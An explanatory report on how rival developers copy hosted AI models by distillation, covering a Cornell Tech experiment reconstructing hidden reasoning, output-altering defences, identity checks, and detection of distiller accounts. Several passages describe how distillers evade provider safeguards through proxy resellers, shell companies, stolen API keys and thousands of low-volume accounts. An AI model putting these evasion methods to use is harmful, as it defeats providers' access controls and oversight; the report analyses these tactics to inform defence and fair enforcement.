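A rival that cannot extract a model's reasoning may be able to produce a usable substitute. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this with GPT-5.4 mini, which gives customers only answers and summaries. They used its outputs to train a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The small model solved 68.4 per cent of MATH500, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, after training on the answers alone, and 76.0 per cent after training on the answers together with reasoning the team had reconstructed. They also tested it on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and on LiveCodeBench, which covers programming.

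| What the student was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reconstructed reasoning | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers and openly available reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

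The improvement from 68.4 to 76.0 per cent overstates what the student gained, because training on answers alone had lowered its score. With reconstructed reasoning, it scored 4.8 points higher than it had before any of this training. The near-zero scores in the second and third rows also seem to reflect the student no longer giving answers in a form the tests could mark, more than lost knowledge. Reconstructed reasoning did not improve its programming.

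The last row is a harder test, because a rival can train on R1's reasoning without deceiving anyone. Reconstructed reasoning beat R1's by 3.8 points on MATH500, tied on JEEBench and lost on LiveCodeBench. When the student model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, R1's reasoning did better on MATH500, by 59.6 per cent to 52.4. In this experiment, a rival would have gained little by copying the hosted model instead of R1.

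That is partly because there was little to gain from copying GPT-5.4 mini, which scores about the same as R1 on MATH500 and slightly lower on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues also used R1 to reconstruct the reasoning, so some of the benefit may have come from R1. When they used a much weaker open model instead, Qwen reached 73.2 per cent on MATH500 after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 63.2 per cent after training on the weak model's own reasoning. Most of that ten-point difference presumably came from GPT-5.4 mini's replies. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be most useful when, as here, the hosted model is far better than anything the rival already has.

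Qwen's score on MATH500 also rose with more replies, from 67.0 per cent with 5,000 to 80.8 per cent with 15,000. At OpenAI's prices, 10,000 replies cost $173.28. Anthropic attributed 15 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek, so a provider that looks for distillers by their volume could easily miss a customer who bought so few.

Hiding a teacher model's chains of thought can keep the text secret, but it offers limited protection because a student model can be trained on reasoning reconstructed from the teacher's answers. The reconstruction has to lead to the right answer, but it doesn't have to match the teacher's reasoning. In the earlier arithmetic example, anyone who knows that the answer is 21 can write out a correct derivation, whether or not the teacher used Euclid's algorithm. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how closely their reconstructions resemble GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning, and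 argue that the resemblance makes no practical difference.

Real reasoning can still be more useful than a reconstruction. Because R1's reasoning is public, Zhang and colleagues could reconstruct it as though it were hidden and compare the result with the original. With reconstructions from the weaker open model, Qwen scored 71.8 per cent on MATH500, almost the same as the 72.2 per cent it scored with R1's real reasoning. On JEEBench, Qwen started at 28.3 per cent and reached 36.3 with reconstructed reasoning and 43.7 with real reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe this as matching the real reasoning, but the reconstructed reasoning produced only about half of the improvement on JEEBench.

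OpenAI's own experiment supports the same conclusion. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, using either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries, followed by a little reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces did better, according to O’Shei. This result supports hiding the full traces, but the experiment did not test reconstructed traces, so it does not show how much of the advantage a determined rival could recover by reconstructing them.

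Hiding the chain of thought probably gives more protection on harder problems. Reconstructing a path to the answer is easy when open models can nearly solve the problem themselves. But for a research calculation that no open model can do, knowing the final number may not be enough to work out the steps, in which case the hidden reasoning would contain something a rival could not easily supply. Zhang and colleagues did not test problems that hard, and their student models were far smaller than the models that Moonshot or DeepSeek would want to improve.

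### Outputs altered to resist distillation

Providers could also leave text visible but make it worse training material. Zhang and colleagues mention two techniques, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, for producing reasoning that reaches a correct answer but is hard for a student model to imitate. A model usually has several acceptable choices for the next token, and antidistillation sampling favours the ones that are likely to train a student badly. A reader might notice nothing odd, but a student trained on many such traces should learn less than it would from unaltered ones.

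Each of these choices moves the teacher away from the token it would otherwise have picked. Small changes may still let a student learn most of what it would have learned from the original text, but larger ones start to reduce the quality of the teacher's own work. Cruder alterations have done little in small tests. Paraphrasing a teacher's replies barely hurts the student, and adding misleading examples makes it less fluent in conversation without much damage to its mathematics or programming. Removing the chain of thought altogether has a much larger effect on mathematics, but students have still learned to program without it.

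Zhang and colleagues argue that altering the reasoning cannot prevent copying by itself, because a rival can ignore the altered reasoning and reconstruct its own from the answer. To prevent this, the provider would have to alter the answers, which it can do much less without making them less useful to customers. A customer who asks for a program needs one that works, and a working program is good training material. Zhang and colleagues conclude that obscuring the reasoning makes models less transparent to users without preventing others from copying their abilities.

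That loss of transparency would affect ordinary users. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning to see why it suggested a drug needs the steps that led to the suggestion, in an order that makes sense. Text chosen partly to confuse another model might leave out a step or emphasise a reason that hardly mattered. The doctor would be worse off than with no reasoning, because they could mistake the altered trace for the real explanation. A safety researcher looking for signs of misbehaviour in the trace would face the same problem.

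In February, Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That would be difficult if every customer received the same altered text. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's text, might do less harm. They do not prevent copying, but they could provide evidence of it if they survived in the student model. It is still unknown whether they would survive reconstruction and further training.

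A provider could instead alter replies only for accounts it suspects of distillation. Most customers would lose nothing, but the fairness of this approach would depend on how well the provider knows who its customers are. An honest company that the provider wrongly suspected would be worse off than one that a classifier had blocked. A blocked request fails visibly, so the company can complain, whereas it could build products on subtly worse replies for months without noticing.

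## Whether platforms can tell who is using their models

A provider can ask for documents, alter its replies or close accounts, but it can't do so fairly without knowing which accounts belong to distillers. In June 2026 Anthropic could not even tell reliably which of its users were foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers to prove who they are, and both search their traffic for distillers.

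### What customers have to prove

Most customers can open an account with little more than contact details and a way to pay. Providers ask for proof of identity before they unlock certain models, or when an account looks suspicious.

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, and may suspend accounts that use the API anywhere else. In April 2025 it began verifying organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that someone had to show a government-issued ID, and that each ID could verify only one organisation within 90 days. By August 2026 the rules were stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and may have to take a selfie. For some products, the business must also give its legal name,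 address and registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records.

Anthropic had similar checks by August 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users who want certain capabilities may have to show a physical ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that the company can demand verification when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail.

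Besides verifying users, providers cap how much each account can use and raise the cap for established customers. The strictest vetting applies to models on restricted release, for which the developer or the government approves each user.

The companies differ most over ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excluded companies controlled by owners in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses from those places. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that a policy update clarifying the regional rules would take effect on 12 November 2026.

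OpenAI and Google were more permissive in July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). OpenAI restricted access in China and Hong Kong but served some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, where it thought it could enforce its rules. Google allowed its services in Hong Kong and Singapore, under terms that forbid distillation.

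The banking rules that Egan and Heim took as their model require banks to check every customer, whereas an AI provider decides for itself when to ask for an ID. Anthropic's ownership test resembles the US Treasury's 50 per cent rule, which extends blocking sanctions to the subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. But the Treasury's rule starts at 50 per cent ownership, while Anthropic's test requires more than 50 per cent. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a European company would therefore fall outside Anthropic's test, unless Anthropic decided that the Chinese partner controlled it.

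An identity check also proves less on an AI platform than at a bank. It shows who opened the account, but anyone with the API key can send requests. Although bank customers can share their passwords too, stolen money has to go to another account, where investigators may be able to trace it. But someone who saves a model's reply can send it to a colleague without leaving a record the provider could find.

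### Four kinds of signal, split between companies

Providers therefore also watch what happens after sign-up. CNAS suggests what might reveal a distiller in each of its four kinds of signal. The prompts may ask for reasoning, graded answers or training examples in bulk. Identity details may show that the account is new or that its credentials belong to someone else. Network data may show that the requests come from a home connection or from somewhere that doesn't match the registered address. Behaviour over time may show that the account switches to a new model as soon as it comes out.

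Each signal has innocent explanations. A new account on a home connection could easily belong to a student. But if 500 such accounts send variations of one prompt on the same afternoon, they probably aren't independent. The provider can only notice this pattern if it sees all the accounts, and the route a request takes determines how much each company sees.

| Who is looking | Prompts and replies | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
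|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own API | Yes | The account holder | Yes | On its own API only |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Yes | The account holder | Yes | On its own platform only |
| Developer whose model that cloud company runs | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Aggregator | Yes, in passing | Its own customer | Yes | Everything the customer sends through it |
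| Company running the model behind an aggregator | Yes | Perhaps only the aggregator | Perhaps only the aggregator's | A fragment |
| Proxy reseller that forwards requests | Yes, in principle | Its own customer | Yes | Everything the customer sends through it |
| Company running the model behind a proxy reseller | Yes | False or stolen | The reseller's | Mixed with other customers' requests |

The third row applies to Claude on Amazon Bedrock but not on Microsoft's Foundry. A hospital may choose Bedrock because AWS promises not to share customers' prompts or replies with the companies that make the models, but the same promise hides a distiller's prompts and replies from the developer. CNAS adds that privacy commitments may restrict what a cloud company's own staff can do with the signals, and that the signals may be scattered across its security and commercial teams.

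The companies that could identify a distiller often have little reason to try. Cloud companies also sell open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so they don't depend on any one developer staying ahead. Aggregators earn more money when they process more requests. An aggregator may know which customer sent a suspicious request, but it has no obligation to tell the company that runs the model, according to CNAS. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but a distiller can leave it off.

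EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that, from 20 November, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models would need its approval. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its own features. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to ask honest aggregators about their customers, but a reseller that already uses false names is unlikely to apply.

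### Thousands of accounts that each do little

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe how Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across proxy resellers (which the agencies call "transfer stations"), developers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators. When a provider blocks one route, the Chinese companies switch to another.

Limits on individual accounts are almost useless against distillers who spread their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 exchanges, the distillers would have needed 32,000 accounts, and a user whose coding agent called Claude 300 times per task would have hit the cap during the second task.

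The average hides large differences. Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic's September report has enough detail about three later campaigns to work out a daily rate:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
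| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

If Alibaba spread the work evenly, each of its accounts sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night, at its peak. A limit on requests per account might have caught that, but no limit that customers would tolerate could catch accounts averaging six requests a day.

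Moonshot's prompts were also hard to recognise as distillation, because many of them came from people doing real work. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar. CNAS points out that a reseller cannot hide the prompts from the company running the model, but a genuine prompt reveals very little by itself.

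An account can also pass identity checks without revealing who is really using the model. Proxy services sometimes use API keys stolen from real customers, who may have passed every check. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought saved conversations from data vendors. Account checks cannot directly stop such purchases because the buyer doesn't need an account.

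Anthropic's changing figures for Alibaba suggest that an ongoing campaign is hard to measure. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had told senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Either the campaign grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic had at first identified only part of it.

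The three agencies recommend that providers look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and individual customers with the traffic of a large enterprise. These signs would fit Alibaba's busiest days much better than Moonshot's forwarded requests. They would also fit an honest company that had tested Claude on a small scale and then moved all its work from a competitor overnight. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud companies and aggregators, which is more useful against distillers who spread their requests thinly.

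### Subsidiaries under their own names

Some Chinese companies have gained access without using false identities. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts the Pentagon's purchases, not sales by AI companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because American export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not restricted.

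InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI said it considered more than a company's nationality. In June it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba that it suspected of distillation, and told the US government. Google conceded that restrictions based on geography alone are easy to evade. Anthropic admitted that its wider ban was hard to enforce, and had begun closing some of the ways around it the week before.

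The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares this with the spyware industry, whose companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. When controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market. The Atlantic Council wants every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose its real owners. It also wants governments to track the officers and owners of restricted companies, who could otherwise start again under a new company name.

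Disclosure would work well for a subsidiary that carries its parent's name, but less well for a shell company like MiniMax's, whose owners would have to lie. The lie might help prosecutors, because it would be evidence of fraud and they would not have to prove what happened to the model's replies.

It is less clear that providers should exclude every Chinese subsidiary. OpenAI could identify the Alibaba affiliates on its API and cut them off, whereas Anthropic banned such companies and had to find Alibaba behind thousands of false accounts. A customer who signs up openly is easier to watch and to sue. But a complete ban lets Anthropic close an account as soon as it learns who owns it, without having to show that the customer was distilling. Alibaba may also have had false accounts at OpenAI, so these two cases can't show which policy prevents more copying.

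### Why most flagged accounts could be honest

Even an accurate detection system can flag more honest customers than distillers, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. In an invented example, a platform has one million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to distillers. If its system catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 1,800 distillers' accounts and 9,980 honest ones.

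Distillers flagged: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800

Honest accounts flagged: 998,000 × 1% = 9,980

Share of flagged accounts that belong to distillers: 1,800 ÷ 11,780 = about 15%

The system judges about 99 per cent of all accounts correctly, but it is wrong about 85 per cent of the ones it flags. The platform could improve on this in several ways:

| Change to the invented example | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share that are distillers |
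|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1% | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |
| Check only 50,000 new accounts, which include every distiller | 1,800 | 480 | 79% |
| Add an independent second check that confirms 90% of the flagged distillers and clears 95% of the flagged honest accounts | 1,620 | 499 | 76% |

The third row shows why Anthropic's focus on new accounts makes sense, but a distiller with a stolen key may be using an account that is several years old. The second check in the last row helps only if it relies on different evidence than the first, because a reviewer who looks at the same chart of request volumes will probably make the same mistake as the software.

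Providers should therefore investigate a flagged customer before concluding that the customer is distilling their model. The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. In the first version of the example, more than five in six of the customers who received altered replies would be honest.

Platforms could afford to have people review this many cases. If each of the 11,780 cases took half an hour, the work would take 5,890 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three people. Reviewers could ask what the customer's software does, look at the company's records and check whether someone has stolen a key. They could also investigate linked accounts together. If 300 accounts share a payment method and a set of prompts, one investigation may settle all 300 cases. A shared reseller is weaker evidence of a link, because resellers also have ordinary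 customers.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and the customer should know enough about the accusation to answer it. A provider cannot judge how accurate its accusations are from appeals alone. Some honest customers will switch to a competitor without appealing, and some distillers will appeal because they lose nothing by trying.

Treating honest customers better would not catch the 200 distillers that the system missed. If each of them collected 667 exchanges, together they would have about 133,000, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

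### What checks cost honest users

Anthropic's verification partner, Persona Identities, collects and holds users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its systems or train models on them, but it can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists facial geometry templates, which Illinois and some other places treat as biometric data. Users can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password. According to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, some users were worried about what would happen to their data. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, raises the same concern about OpenAI's checks, warning that biometric data could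 be sold if a verification company went bankrupt.

Monitoring how people use a model also means reading what they write. In its September report, Anthropic described the work of several people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded to Claude. One was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive internal code and passwords. Moonshot was responsible for sending the material, but a provider's investigators can still learn a great deal this way about people who never opened an account with the provider.

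Some honest people can't pass the checks. OpenAI rejects digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs and any ID from a country it doesn't support. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions. Its staff can't override a result or give further details about a decision, though some customers can retry or appeal. A consultant who manages accounts for three small companies can verify only one of them. An unverified complaint, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, says OpenAI rejected a developer's first attempt even though the process seemed to go smoothly, and offered no retry.

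Customers who fail OpenAI's identity check keep the access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't verify their identity, but it bans accounts that fail a check it demanded over suspected abuse. An honest customer without an accepted ID could therefore lose their account if Anthropic's software wrongly flags them for abuse.

A post on the technology forum Hacker News on 24 November 2026 described a possible mistake of this kind. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* that the anonymous poster claimed Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company didn't train any models, and suspected that Anthropic had misread the automated tests the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings.

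The story remains unverified. The author did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. A distiller could have written the same post. Still, the explanation is plausible, because such tests, like distillation, automatically send many similar requests and save the answers. Several readers suggested instead that someone had used a stolen key, in which case Anthropic could have been right about the requests but wrong about who sent them. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including requests made with a stolen key.

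A company cannot easily prove that it has never trained a model. It can show what its requests were for, and Cornelißen advises customers to keep usage logs and use separate keys for tests and products. Collecting that evidence in 24 hours would be hard for a small company, particularly if the message arrived on a Friday evening. A provider worried about further copying while it waited could slow the account down instead of closing it.

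### Enforcement in stages and shared intelligence

People who favour strong action against distillation can answer many of these objections, because they don't expect one check to identify distillers. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and then act against the whole network, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. In February it confirmed some of its findings with other companies that had seen the same activity. Evidence of that kind corresponds to the independent second check in the invented example.

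CNAS proposes an industry forum in which developers, cloud companies and aggregators would exchange signals in real time. The proposal is based on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that other platforms can remove it quickly. Matching hashed prompts would be harder, because an ordinary hash changes completely when someone alters a single word, and Anthropic reported tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. The forum would need a method that produces similar hashes for similar prompts, but those hashes may reveal more about the original prompts.

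In June, CNAS proposed building on the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI was not a member at the time. Aggregators would also have to join, since they can link requests to customers developers can't see. The National Security Agency could add information about who operates particular proxy networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would give smaller developers guidance on checking customers and spotting unusual traffic.

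CNAS also proposes imposing sanctions in stages, with full blocking of Chinese developers only if milder measures fail. This order makes sense because the evidence from a single account can be weak, and investigators would need a pattern across many accounts before anyone faced the harshest penalties. It offers less protection to a customer whom a provider has wrongly banned, since the provider can still act alone and without a court.

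### Figures that would show how well the checks work

Anthropic's reports on distillation count the accounts and exchanges that it caught. To judge its checks, outsiders would also need to know:

- how many accounts it flagged for distillation, how many it banned, and how many bans it later reversed;
- how many exchanges a typical distiller collected before the ban;
- how these results differed between new and established accounts, and between Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms.

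Providers could publish all of this without revealing how their detection systems work. The number of reversed bans would be especially useful if providers reported distillation separately from spam and other abuse.

The hardest figure to obtain is the number of distillers that a provider misses. An independent auditor could estimate it by examining a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample would have to be large because distillers are rare. In the invented example, about one unflagged account in 5,000 belongs to a distiller, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain only about two. A planned test would be cheaper. With the provider's permission, auditors could open several hundred accounts under different identities and through different routes, then use some to imitate a distillation campaign and the others to imitate ordinary business testing. They would record what share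 of each group the provider banned and how long it took. This would give outsiders their first independent estimate of how often the provider misses distillers and how often it bans legitimate businesses.
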